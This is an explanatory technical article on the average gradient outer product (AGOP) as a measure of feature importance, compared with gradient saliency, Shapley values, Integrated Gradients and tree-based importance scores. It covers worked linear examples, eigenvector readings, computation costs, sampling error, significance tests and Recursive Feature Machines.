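# The average gradient outer product (AGOP) as a feature-importance measure, compared with Shapley values, gradient saliency and tree-based scores

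## What are the four kinds of importance score, and what does each claim?

A feature-importance score is a number that measures how much a predictive model depends on one of its inputs. A bank that predicts loan defaults from income, age and postcode may want to know whether its predictions depend heavily on postcode. A geneticist with a model of disease risk may want to know which few of 20,000 genes the model uses. Nobody can get these answers by reading the parameters of a large model, so people compute scores, and they have developed many methods for doing so.

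The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is a matrix that summarises how steeply a model's output changes across a dataset. The other three kinds of score are older. Shapley values divide credit among features by a rule from game theory, gradient saliency scores use the model's slope around a single input, and tree-based scores were developed for decision trees. The four measure different things, although analysts often treat them as interchangeable measures of "importance".

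All four scores start from a trained model, a function f that takes d numbers, the features x = (x_1, …, x_d), and returns one number f(x), such as a predicted price or the score for a class. The partial derivative ∂_j f(x) is the rate at which the output changes when feature j alone changes slightly. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of all d partial derivatives at x.

A feature's "importance" can mean at least three things: how much the output changes when the feature changes slightly, how much of the gap between a prediction and a reference prediction the feature accounts for, or how much accuracy the model loses without the feature. The four families do not correspond neatly to these meanings, so the definitions below are grouped by meaning rather than by family.

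### How far the output moves under a small change

Gradient saliency is the simplest score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses it to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a network's score for a class. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. Near any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The saliency of pixel j in image x is therefore |∂_j f(x)|, where f is the class score. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. For colour images, the saliency is the largest such value across the pixel's colour channels.

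The AGOP uses the same derivatives at many inputs. In the definition that Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, give, one takes the gradient at each of n data points, multiplies it by its own transpose to get a d × d matrix, and averages:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

The AGOP's diagonal entry for feature j is M_jj = (1/n) Σ (∂_j f(x_i))², the mean squared slope in that feature. This is gradient saliency, squared and averaged over the data. Squaring keeps positive and negative slopes from canceling. For f(x) = x² on data symmetric around zero, the slopes average to zero, but their squares average to four times the mean of x². Each off-diagonal entry averages the product of the slopes in two different features. The leading eigenvectors of the whole matrix are the combinations of features along which the output varies most.

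A slope can miss a feature's effect on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which correctly describes the effect of small changes but doesn't explain why the output is 1 and not 0. Averaging over the data helps only if some data points lie below 1, because the AGOP here is the fraction of points that do.

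### How much a feature contributes to the difference from a reference

To explain why the output is 1 and not 0, one has to say where the 0 comes from. Sundararajan and colleagues fix a baseline input x′, for instance a black image, and move in a straight line from it to the actual input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, multiplies the distance that each feature travels by its average slope along the way:

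IG_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹ ∂_j f(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

These attributions add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′). In the flat example with baseline 0, the feature changes by 2 at an average slope of ½, so its attribution is 1, the full change in f. The method therefore uses gradients to measure the feature's contribution to the output rather than the output's sensitivity to the feature.

Shapley values reach a contribution by another route. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a group of players: let the players join one at a time, note how much each arrival adds, and average over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to single predictions under the name SHAP. The players are the features in the set F, and v(S) is the output one would expect from the model knowing only the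 features in S. Feature j then gets

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over all subsets S of the other features. The factor with the factorials is just the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The values sum to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that add up to the output, give absent features nothing, and never lower a feature's credit when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This is a strong argument for the averaging rule, but it doesn't determine v. Choosing v requires deciding what "absent" means for a model that always needs all d inputs, and the variants of SHAP differ mainly in that choice.

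The two contribution methods can also disagree with each other. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x_1, x_2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x_1, because x_1 is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley rule gives each feature ½, because the minimum rises only when the second feature is added, and each feature comes second in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

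Contribution and sensitivity can also point in different directions. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) uses the example f = x_1 − x_2 at the input (1, −1), where the output is 2. The gradient is (1, −1). Integrated Gradients from the origin gives (1, 1), since each feature contributed +1. This attribution divides the credit fairly, but it is a bad guide to intervention because moving the input in the direction (1, 1) does not change the output.

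### How much accuracy the model loses without a feature

Unlike the scores described so far, permutation importance uses the true outcome y. It measures how much worse the model predicts after we shuffle one feature's values among the rows of the data, so that they carry no information about y. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as a ratio of the error after shuffling to the error before it. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means that the model did not rely on the feature. Other authors report the difference instead.

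Ratios below 1 are also possible. Fisher and colleagues describe a model that treats a feature as positively related to the outcome when the relation is negative, so shuffling the feature improves the predictions. For example, if the model is f(x) = x, the truth is y = −x and x has mean zero, shuffling x halves the squared error. The AGOP diagonal entry for x is 1, as it would be if the model had the sign right, because it measures how much the output changes with x, regardless of whether those changes make the predictions more accurate.

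Impurity importance applies only to decision trees. A tree makes predictions by repeatedly splitting groups of data points in two, each time according to whether some feature is above a threshold. When the outcome y is a number, the impurity of a group is the variance of y within it. The importance of feature j is the sum, over all splits that use j, of the drop in variance times the fraction of the data being split (Scornet, 2020, *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*). A random forest averages this over its trees. Popular software such as XGBoost and scikit-learn reports essentially the same sum by default, sometimes under the name "gain" (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*).

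Scornet shows that, within one tree, the importances of all features plus the remaining training error add up exactly to the variance of y. Impurity importance therefore divides the variance that the tree explains on its training data among the features. Permutation importance needs no tree and can use fresh data, so the two scores can differ when a tree has fitted noise.

### One prediction or many, and the model or the world

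Saliency, Integrated Gradients and SHAP are local explanations, which describe one prediction at a time. The AGOP, permutation importance and impurity importance are global and describe a model's behaviour over a dataset. Local scores can be averaged to give a global one, and the usual global SHAP score is the mean of |φ_j| over the data.

Averaging over a dataset can hide which features matter for individual predictions. Beaglehole and colleagues construct a function that depends on x_1, x_3 and x_5 when x_0 is positive, and on x_9, x_11 and x_13 otherwise. A single AGOP for the whole dataset correctly marks all seven features as relevant, but a global ranking cannot show that no individual prediction uses more than four of them.

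An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, but a faithful explanation can still mislead readers about the data. Suppose x_2 is an exact copy of x_1. The models f = x_1 and f = x_2 make identical predictions on every row, but the AGOP diagonal is (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. Both diagonals are faithful, but neither shows which feature matters outside the model. The data can't settle that either, because the two features are equal in every row.

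To address this problem, Fisher and colleagues computed the range of permutation importance across all models in a class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. They then applied this method to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending whose workings they could not inspect. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

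Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of local methods, write that most attributions are associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. Interpreting them as causal effects requires assumptions about how the data arose, which authors seldom state. They also conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Their survey doesn't cover the AGOP, which is a global measure, but this conclusion probably applies to it too. The AGOP needs no baseline, but it depends on which data points are averaged and on the units of the features.

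### A linear model on which the scores agree

The differences hardly matter in the following setting. Let f(x) = β·x = 3x_1 − 2x_2 + 0.5x_3, and let the true outcome be f(x) plus independent noise. The features are independent and uniform between −√3 and √3, so each has mean 0 and variance 1.

The gradient is β at every point, so the AGOP is M = ββᵀ. Its diagonal holds the squares β_j², and its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue points along β. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to φ_j = β_j(x_j − E[x_j]), which is β_j x_j here because the features have mean zero. Integrated Gradients gives the same values when the baseline is the mean.

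Permutation importance replaces x_j with an independent draw x̃_j. The prediction error becomes the original noise plus β_j(x_j − x̃_j). The variance of x_j − x̃_j is 2, so the mean squared error rises by 2β_j².

A linear function has no splits, so impurity importance has to be computed on a tree, which has no useful gradient for the gradient-based scores. Scornet proved that for a tree grown on data from a linear model with independent uniform features, the importance of feature j approaches β_j² times the variance of x_j. The result requires plenty of data and a tree that stops splitting well before it isolates single points.

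| Global score | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, \|β_j\| | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| AGOP diagonal, β_j² | 9 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 2.60 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 18 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Impurity importance of a tree on the same data | 9 | 4 | 0.25 |

The features rank by |β_j| in every row, but their shares of the total differ. Feature x_1 has 68% on the AGOP diagonal and 55% by mean absolute SHAP value, only because the AGOP diagonal squares the slopes. A bar chart of the AGOP diagonal will therefore make a model look more concentrated on its top features than a SHAP chart of the same model.

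The agreement is also only global. At the input (0.1, −1.5, 1), the SHAP values are 0.3, 3 and 0.5, so x_1 ranks last despite having the steepest slope, because its value there is close to its average.

The global scores agree in the table, but two of them can rank features differently even on a linear model with independent, standardised features. The mean absolute SHAP value is |β_j| times the average distance of x_j from its mean, which depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its variance. Suppose a fourth feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance and has a weight of 1.8. Its variance is also 1, but its average distance from the mean is 1, against 0.87 for the uniform features. Its mean absolute SHAP value is therefore 1.8, which puts it ahead of x_2 at 1.73, while its AGOP diagonal entry is 3.24, which puts it behind x_2 at 4.

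### What xRFM leaves open

xRFM is a model for tabular data that uses the AGOP during training to find relevant features. Beaglehole and colleagues posted the paper in August 2025, and their poster followed at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They call the diagonal entries "a natural measure of feature importance", on the ground that these show how much predictions vary when one perturbs a coordinate. On a dataset of California house prices the top feature was longitude. On one of forest cover the leading features were elevation and the distances to roads and to fire points.

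Beaglehole and colleagues judge these rankings sensible, noting, for example, that California's beaches and major cities lie to the west. This tests whether the rankings are plausible, and it concerns the housing market more than the model. If the AGOP ranked longitude first but the model's accuracy depended mainly on something else, this check would not reveal it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation in their discussion section, where they list comparing the AGOP with Shapley values, gradient-based scores and tree-based importance as future work.

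Such a comparison may well find real differences. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Hui and colleagues have since compared an AGOP-based explanation with gradients, Integrated Gradients and an approximation to SHAP on neural networks that forecast El Niño, but they did not include tree-based scores.

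## How is the AGOP computed and read?

The xRFM rankings use only the diagonal of the AGOP, which contains d of the matrix's d² entries. The off-diagonal entries describe how the features act in combination, and one identity is enough to interpret the whole matrix.

### Slopes in every direction

Take a direction v in the input space, written as a vector of length 1. When an input x moves a small distance along v, the output changes at the rate ∇f(x)ᵀv, which is the directional derivative. Multiplying the AGOP by v on both sides gives

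vᵀMv = (1/n) Σ vᵀ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀv = (1/n) Σ (∇f(x_i)ᵀv)²

So vᵀMv is the mean squared slope of the model along v. If v is the unit vector for feature j, this is the diagonal entry M_jj. The same formula works when v is a mixture of features.

An eigenvector w of length 1 with eigenvalue λ satisfies Mw = λw, so wᵀMw = λ. The eigenvalue is therefore the mean squared slope along its eigenvector, and the leading eigenvector is the direction in which the mean squared slope is largest. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is the mean squared length of the gradient. The largest eigenvalue divided by that sum is the share of the model's squared slope that lies along the leading eigenvector.

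Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, give the example f = exp(0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2). Its gradient is f(x) · (0.7, 0.3), so all gradients are parallel and M is a multiple of

[ 0.49 0.21 ]
[ 0.21 0.09 ]

The diagonal gives x_1 84% of the total and x_2 16%, which is a fair description of the two features taken separately. The diagonal can't show that the function depends only on the combination 0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2, but the eigendecomposition can. Only one eigenvalue is non-zero, so the function varies along its eigenvector, (0.7, 0.3), and is flat along (0.3, −0.7).

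Eigenvectors also keep the relative signs of the features, which the diagonal loses because it averages squared partial derivatives. Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, note that two components of equal size and opposite sign suggest that the output rises with one feature and falls with the other. Only the relative sign matters, since w and −w represent the same eigenvector direction.

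The two readings can rank features differently. Constantine and Diaz computed both for a simple seven-input model of the time a piston takes to complete a cycle. The leading eigenvalue accounts for nearly 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and both readings rank surface area and initial gas volume highest. But the diagonal puts the spring coefficient (0.0040) above the piston's weight (0.0032), while the leading eigenvector puts the weight (0.16) above the spring coefficient (0.10). Most of the spring coefficient's effect lies along the other eigenvectors, so the leading one alone doesn't capture it. Constantine and Diaz describe the rankings as consistent, which is true of the inputs that matter most.

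Individual eigenvectors can also be interpreted reliably only when their eigenvalues are well separated. For f = (x_1² + x_2²)/2, with inputs spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, both eigenvalues are 1/3. Every direction is then equally steep on average, and any two perpendicular directions are eigenvectors. Software might return (1, 0) as the leading one, and a reader would wrongly conclude that x_2 doesn't matter. The diagonal doesn't depend on which eigenvectors the software returns, and it gives both features the same score of 1/3.

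### When the model depends on a few combinations

Many functions of d features depend only on s linear combinations of them, with s much smaller than d. Such a function has the form f(x) = g(Bx), where B is an s × d matrix and each row holds the weights of one combination. The relevant subspace is the row space of B, the set of all linear combinations of its rows. Moving an input perpendicular to this subspace leaves Bx unchanged, so the output does not change either.

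By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = Bᵀ∇g(Bx). Substituting this into the definition gives

M = Bᵀ [ (1/n) Σ ∇g(Bx_i) ∇g(Bx_i)ᵀ ] B

Multiplying any vector by M ends with a multiplication by Bᵀ, so the result is a combination of the rows of B. The range of M therefore lies inside the relevant subspace, and M has at most s non-zero eigenvalues. *TrIM* (Baptista, O'Reilly and Xie, 2024) uses this fact to find relevant directions for random forests.

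If the rows of B are independent, the range of M is the full row space of B exactly when the s × s matrix in the brackets is invertible. That matrix is singular if g has zero slope in some direction u at every data point. This can happen because g never depends on u, in which case B has more rows than it needs and the range of M is the smaller, correct subspace. It can also happen because g depends on u only where there are no data points. For the EGOP, this second case can't arise if f is continuously differentiable and the inputs have positive density everywhere in the domain, because a slope that is non-zero at one point is also non-zero in a neighbourhood around it.

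This guarantee does not hold for a finite sample. With n gradients, the rank of M is at most n, so recovering s directions takes at least s points. If the function depends on a single linear combination of the inputs, one point with a non-zero gradient is enough. A step function that equals 1 when b·x is positive and 0 otherwise also depends only on b·x, but its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so M is zero however many points are sampled.

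M identifies the subspace but not the individual rows of B, because many different matrices B describe the same function. M also doesn't ensure that individual features are the right units of analysis. Trivedi, Wang and colleagues (2014) tested this in *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct*, using 50 features and an outcome Σ sin(c_j x_j), where c_1 = 50 and each later coefficient is 0.6 times the one before. They used estimated slopes to choose each data point's close neighbours, then predicted its outcome from those neighbours. Weights for single features, which carry roughly the information in the diagonal of M, improved the predictions. After a random rotation of the inputs, these weights recovered much less of the structure, while the full matrix did about as well as before.

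### What the off-diagonal entries mean

The entry M_12 is the average product of the slopes in x_1 and x_2. A large M_12 does not imply that the two features interact, in the sense that the effect of x_1 depends on the value of x_2, and features can interact even when M_12 is small.

For f = x_1 + x_2, both partial derivatives are 1 everywhere, so M_12 = 1 even though the two effects are additive. For f = x_1·x_2, the gradient is (x_2, x_1). With independent standard normal inputs, M_11 = E[x_2²] = 1, M_22 = E[x_1²] = 1 and M_12 = E[x_1 x_2] = 0, so the EGOP is the identity matrix even though the function is purely an interaction between x_1 and x_2.

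The mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x_1∂x_2 measures the interaction between x_1 and x_2. It is the rate at which the slope in x_1 changes with x_2. The table gives the mean square of this derivative next to the entries of M, for independent normal inputs with variance 1.

| Function | Means of x_1, x_2 | M_11 and M_22 | M_12 | Mean squared mixed derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
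| x_1 − x_2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| x_1·x_2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x_1·x_2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Shifting the inputs of the product from mean 0 to mean 1 changes M_12 from 0 to 1 but doesn't change the interaction.

M_12 describes the effect of changing both features together. If both rise by a small amount ε, the mean squared change in the output is ε²(M_11 + M_22 + 2M_12). That is 4ε² for the sum, 0 for the difference and 2ε² for the product centred at zero. When M_12 is positive, the two slopes tend to have the same sign and the effects of increasing both features reinforce each other, and when it is negative, the effects tend to cancel.

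Dividing M_12 by √(M_11 M_22) gives a number between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 or −1 only when the two slopes keep a fixed ratio at every data point, in which case the model uses the two features as a single combination. The number does not show whether the features interact. For example, it is 1 for both x_1 + x_2, where they don't interact, and exp(x_1 + x_2), where they interact strongly.

### Where the matrix comes from

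The AGOP has several precursors with different purposes. In statistics, Xia, Tong and colleagues (2002) wanted to find the few combinations of features that a regression depends on. In *An adaptive estimation of dimension reduction space*, they proposed an estimator built from outer products of gradients, but only as a starting point for their main method.

Engineers arrived at the AGOP's diagonal separately, while trying to find which parameters of a simulation matter most. In 2009, Sobol' and Kucherenko studied the mean squared partial derivative as a measure of a parameter's importance. Constantine and Diaz note that these measures are exactly the diagonal of the gradient matrix. The measures are popular partly because they take little computation and give an upper bound on the total Sobol index. As Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016) explain in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, this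 makes them useful for screening out unimportant inputs.

Constantine, Dow and Wang then used the eigenvectors instead of the diagonal. They objected to ranking single inputs because a function may vary mainly in directions that don't line up with any one input. They call the span of the leading eigenvectors the active subspace, a term from a 2010 thesis by Russi, and use it to replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation in a few variables.

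When f is not known, as it is for a simulator, it has to be estimated from noisy data. Trivedi and colleagues showed that a rough estimate is enough. They fit a simple kernel regression, approximate the slopes by taking differences of its predictions, and average the outer products. As the data grow, the result converges to the EGOP of the true regression function if the scales used for fitting and differencing shrink at suitable rates. One of their conditions becomes much harder to meet as the number of features grows. In *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023) later smoothed the gradients first and estimated the relevant subspace with an error of order n^(−1/2) for a broad class of input distributions.

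Explaining a trained model is easier than either of these in one respect, because the function is the model itself, so its gradients are available and there is no regression to estimate. But the resulting matrix describes the model and may be a poor estimate of the matrix for the true function, because accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate slopes. Suppose a model equals the true function plus 0.01·sin(1000x_1). Its predictions are off by at most 0.01, but its slope in x_1 is off by as much as 10, and the sine term adds about 50 to M_11.

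### Computing it for a trained model

For a neural network, automatic differentiation computes the gradients by applying the chain rule backwards through the model's operations, which gives all d partial derivatives of one output in a single pass. Hui and colleagues did this at every training input of their El Niño network, which has 2,162 features and roughly 360,000 training inputs. Forming the AGOP matrix and computing its eigenvectors took about 188 seconds on four processor cores.

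A model that supplies no gradients needs difference quotients instead:

∂_j f(x) ≈ [ f(x + t e_j) − f(x − t e_j) ] / 2t

where e_j changes feature j alone and t is a small step. This costs 2d evaluations of the model per data point, or 4,324 for a model with as many features as the El Niño network. The step size matters as well. Baptista and colleagues apply the formula to forests, whose predictions are flat within each cell of the input space, so a step that is too short stays inside the cell and returns zero. They set the estimate to zero if either of the two cells contains no training data.

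Memory limits the use of the full AGOP for large inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its AGOP has about 23 billion entries and takes about 90 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Computing only the diagonal avoids this problem, because it requires storing only a running average of the squared derivative for each of the d inputs.

The leading eigenvectors can also be computed without forming the full matrix. Constantine and colleagues place the gradients side by side as the columns of a d × n matrix G, scaled by 1/√n, so that M = GGᵀ. The singular value decomposition of G yields the eigenvectors of M and the square roots of its eigenvalues. When n is large too, Hui and colleagues recommend a sketch, which is a small matrix that preserves the main directions of a large one. The Frequent Directions method updates the sketch as gradients arrive, so it needs only one pass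 over the data. Randomised Nyström methods make several passes and multiply M by a small block of vectors in each. This takes little compute because, for each vector v, Mv is the average of the gradients after each is multiplied by its dot product with v.

For a classifier with several outputs, Trivedi and Wang (2020), in *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct*, compute an outer product for each class and add them up. Each diagonal entry is then the sum of the mean squared slopes of all the class outputs. This sum can't show which class a feature matters for, so the gradient of a single class's output is better for explaining why a model predicts that class.

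Computing the AGOP from probabilities rather than raw scores can change it substantially. Trivedi and Wang use outputs that have passed through a softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities. In a two-class model, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the raw score. After squaring, a point with p = 0.5 counts over 600 times as much as a point with p = 0.99 and the same raw slope, so the matrix mostly describes the model near its decision boundary. Raw scores avoid this, but adding the same multiple of x_7 to every class score changes M_77 without changing any probability. Probabilities seem the safer default for measuring what the predictions depend on.

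### How many points, and which ones

Even with exact gradients, the AGOP of a sample differs from the EGOP. If no gradient is longer than R, then by a bound that Trivedi and colleagues use, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(6R²/√n) · (√(ln d) + √(ln(1/δ)))

in spectral norm, which is the largest error in vᵀMv over all unit directions v. The number of features enters only through the square root of its logarithm. For 100 features and 95% confidence, about 54,000 points guarantee an error below 0.1R². For 10,000 features the figure is about 82,000. These are worst-case numbers, and far fewer points will often do.

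The AGOP computed from a sample can be far from the EGOP when steep slopes are rare. Suppose the model has a slope of 100 in some feature at one point in 10,000 and is flat in that feature elsewhere. The EGOP's diagonal entry is 100²/10,000 = 1, the same as for a feature with slope 1 everywhere. A sample of 1,000 points has a 90% chance of missing the steep region, in which case the AGOP's entry is 0. Constantine and colleagues give a similar warning about functions that vary only in a small part of the domain.

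A diagonal entry is the average of the squares of n slopes, so its standard error is the standard deviation of those squares divided by √n. Eigenvectors have no such simple formula. Constantine and Diaz use the bootstrap, drawing gradients from the sample with replacement, recomputing the eigenvectors each time and looking at their spread, while keeping the signs consistent. They also cite a bound in which the error of the estimated active subspace is inversely proportional to the gap between the last eigenvalue they keep and the first one they drop. When that gap is small, the eigenvectors can be unreliable even if the matrix is accurate.

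Researchers don't agree on whether to average over training inputs or fresh ones. Baptista and colleagues prove their guarantees for a separate sample of inputs, but reuse the training inputs in their experiments because data may be scarce. Hui and colleagues also use training inputs. This could be a problem because a model that has fit noisy outcomes may have unusual slopes at the training points. Computing the AGOP doesn't require the outcomes y, so a held-out version needs only unlabelled inputs. Comparing the diagonals of the two versions takes little computation, and papers could report this check more often.

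### Telling a small entry from zero

A fitted network almost never has exactly zero slope in an irrelevant feature, so a way to judge small diagonal entries is useful. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) develops a test whose statistic is the mean squared partial derivative of the fitted network with respect to feature j. This is the feature's diagonal entry in the AGOP when the mean is taken over the data's own distribution. The null hypothesis is that the true regression function has a mean squared slope of zero in feature j. Horel and Giesecke derived the statistic's large-sample distribution under the null, and the test rejects the null if the observed value is in the top 5% of that distribution.

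The theory needs strong assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer with sigmoid-type units, and the number of units grows slowly with the sample.
- Training minimises squared error and comes close to the optimum.
- The true function is very smooth, with bounded derivatives up to order d/2 + 2.
- The features have a bounded, strictly positive density on a box, which rules out categorical features and exact copies.

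In Horel and Giesecke's simulation, eight features are uniform between −1 and 1, and the outcome is 8 + x_1² + x_2x_3 + cos(x_4) + exp(x_5x_6) + 0.1x_7 plus a little noise. For a network trained on 100,000 points, the mean squared slope is 1.31 for x_1, where the exact value is 4/3. It is 0.010 for x_7, matching the exact value of 0.1², and 0.000004 for the irrelevant x_8. So the slopes of a well-fitted network can be accurate, at least for a smooth function with plenty of data. Horel and Giesecke also retrained the network without each feature in turn and recorded the loss in accuracy. By that measure, x_5 and x_6 rank highest and x_1 ranks fifth, although x_1 has by far the largest mean squared slope.

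They then repeated the test on 250 simulated datasets. It detected all seven relevant features every time, but its false-positive rate depended heavily on how they approximated the limiting distribution. With a series expansion, the test flagged x_8 in 35% of the datasets, seven times the nominal 5%. With simulation using 500 random networks, it never flagged x_8, and did so in only 0.4% of the datasets when some of the features were correlated. A test at the 5% level that never gives a false alarm is too cautious, although they call this performance perfect. The caution didn't prevent detection here because even the weakest real effect was over 2,000 times the size of the noise entry. The test may detect weaker effects less reliably.

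On 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, the test found 64 of 68 features significant. The last sale price scored highest at 1.64, followed by the area of the land (1.62) and the month of sale (1.34), while the floor area of the house scored 0.06. These data fit the theory's assumptions poorly. The month takes only twelve values, so it has no density, and with 68 features the smoothness condition involves derivatives of order 36. Because nearly all the features are significant, they can be ranked only by the size of their entries.

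The test concerns the true regression function, whereas faithfulness concerns this particular network. The non-zero slope is enough to show that the network responds to x_8, though very slightly.

### Averaging near one input

A single matrix for the whole dataset can hide directions that dominate locally. The function (x_1² + x_2²)/2 has gradient (x_1, x_2), so it varies almost entirely with x_1 near the input (0.9, 0) and almost entirely with x_2 near (0, 0.9). The global matrix is a multiple of the identity, so it shows neither of these local directions.

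Kokot, Hemmady and colleagues (2026), in *Local EGOP for Continuous Index Learning*, study functions of this kind, in which only a few directions matter at each point but those directions change from place to place. They replace the equal weights of the AGOP with weights w_i that add up to 1 and are larger for data points close to a chosen input x*:

L(x*) = Σ w_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

It is hard to decide which points count as close to x*, so their algorithm uses the matrix L itself. It starts with a round neighbourhood of x*, fits small linear regressions there to estimate the gradients, and forms L from them. Then it redefines distance as (x_i − x*)ᵀL(x_i − x*), blending in the previous round's matrix for stability. Points that differ from x* only in flat directions now count as close, so the neighbourhood stretches along those directions and narrows along the steep ones. The algorithm repeats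 these steps with a shrinking scale and keeps the round that best predicts left-out data points.

Kokot and colleagues prove that when the function varies only along a low-dimensional curved surface, the prediction error falls at a rate set by the dimension of the surface instead of the number of features. But the method requires a separate run for every input of interest, and the computation per round grows with the cube of the number of features.

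Their aim is to predict f(x*) from data, but the weighted matrix can also be used to explain a trained model if it is computed from the model's own gradients. If the neighbourhood shrinks to the point x*, L becomes ∇f(x*)∇f(x*)ᵀ, whose diagonal is the squared gradient saliency at that input. If the neighbourhood grows to cover all the data equally, L becomes the AGOP. Beaglehole and colleagues' function switches between two sets of features according to the sign of x_0, so a neighbourhood well inside the positive side would pick out only x_1, x_3 and x_5. The right width for an explanation is an open question, since a trained model's gradients involve no prediction error that could be used to choose it.

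## Does the AGOP show what a model has learned?

People usually compute the AGOP to describe a trained model. In a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), the kind of model that xRFM builds on, the AGOP is also part of the model itself, so it is more directly linked to what the model has learned.

### A model that rescales its inputs by the AGOP

An RFM starts from a kernel machine, which predicts the outcome at a new input x from its similarity to each training point:

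f(x) = Σ α_i K(x, x_i)

The kernel K is a fixed measure of similarity, and training only chooses the weights α_i. An ordinary kernel counts differences in every feature equally, so irrelevant features can make two points count as dissimilar when their outcomes are the same. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, which *Science* published in 2024, put a matrix M inside the kernel to correct this:

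K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)))

The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all features count equally.
2. Fit the kernel machine by solving a linear system for the α_i.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function over the training inputs, and use it, or a power of it, as the new M.
4. Go back to step 2, usually for no more than ten rounds.

Suppose the first AGOP is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.04. In the next round, a squared difference in x_1 counts 100 times as much as the same squared difference in x_2. If the second entry were zero, the next model could not respond to x_2. Later models could not recover x_2 either, because every gradient of the new function is the AGOP times some vector, so the slope in x_2 stays at zero.

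This gives the matrix a causal role that it doesn't have in other models. However, the M inside a fitted RFM is the AGOP of the previous round's function, and it matches the AGOP of the final function only if the iterations have converged. Beaglehole and colleagues keep the model from whichever round predicts best on validation data, so finding the slopes of that model requires computing its AGOP afresh.

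The rescaling does improve predictions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy on 121 tabular classification datasets, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without the AGOP step.

Another way to choose M is automatic relevance determination, an older technique for Gaussian processes, which are kernel models that also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. It picks the diagonal M that makes the training data most likely. Gedon, Abedsoltan and colleagues (2023), in *On Feature Learning of Recursive Feature Machines and Automatic Relevance Determination*, compared these weights with those of an RFM restricted to the diagonal of the AGOP. The two sets were highly correlated on various tabular datasets and less so on others.

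We should expect some disagreement because the two kinds of weight respond to different things. A Gaussian process can fit a steep straight line with a tiny weight on the feature because the line doesn't bend, but the steepness directly raises the feature's AGOP entry. Where the two rankings agree, that is some evidence that the ranking isn't an artefact of one training procedure.

### The Neural Feature Ansatz

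An ordinary neural network has no step that uses the AGOP, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that training produces much the same result as such a step would. They call this the Neural Feature Ansatz. An ansatz is a working assumption to be checked later.

The first layer of a network multiplies the input by a weight matrix W. The layer's Gram matrix, WᵀW, measures how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of the input, and its diagonal entry for feature j is the sum of the squared weights on that feature. The ansatz is that WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP. The ansatz also applies to deeper layers, with gradients taken with respect to the layer's input. Later papers allow WᵀW to be proportional to a power of the AGOP.

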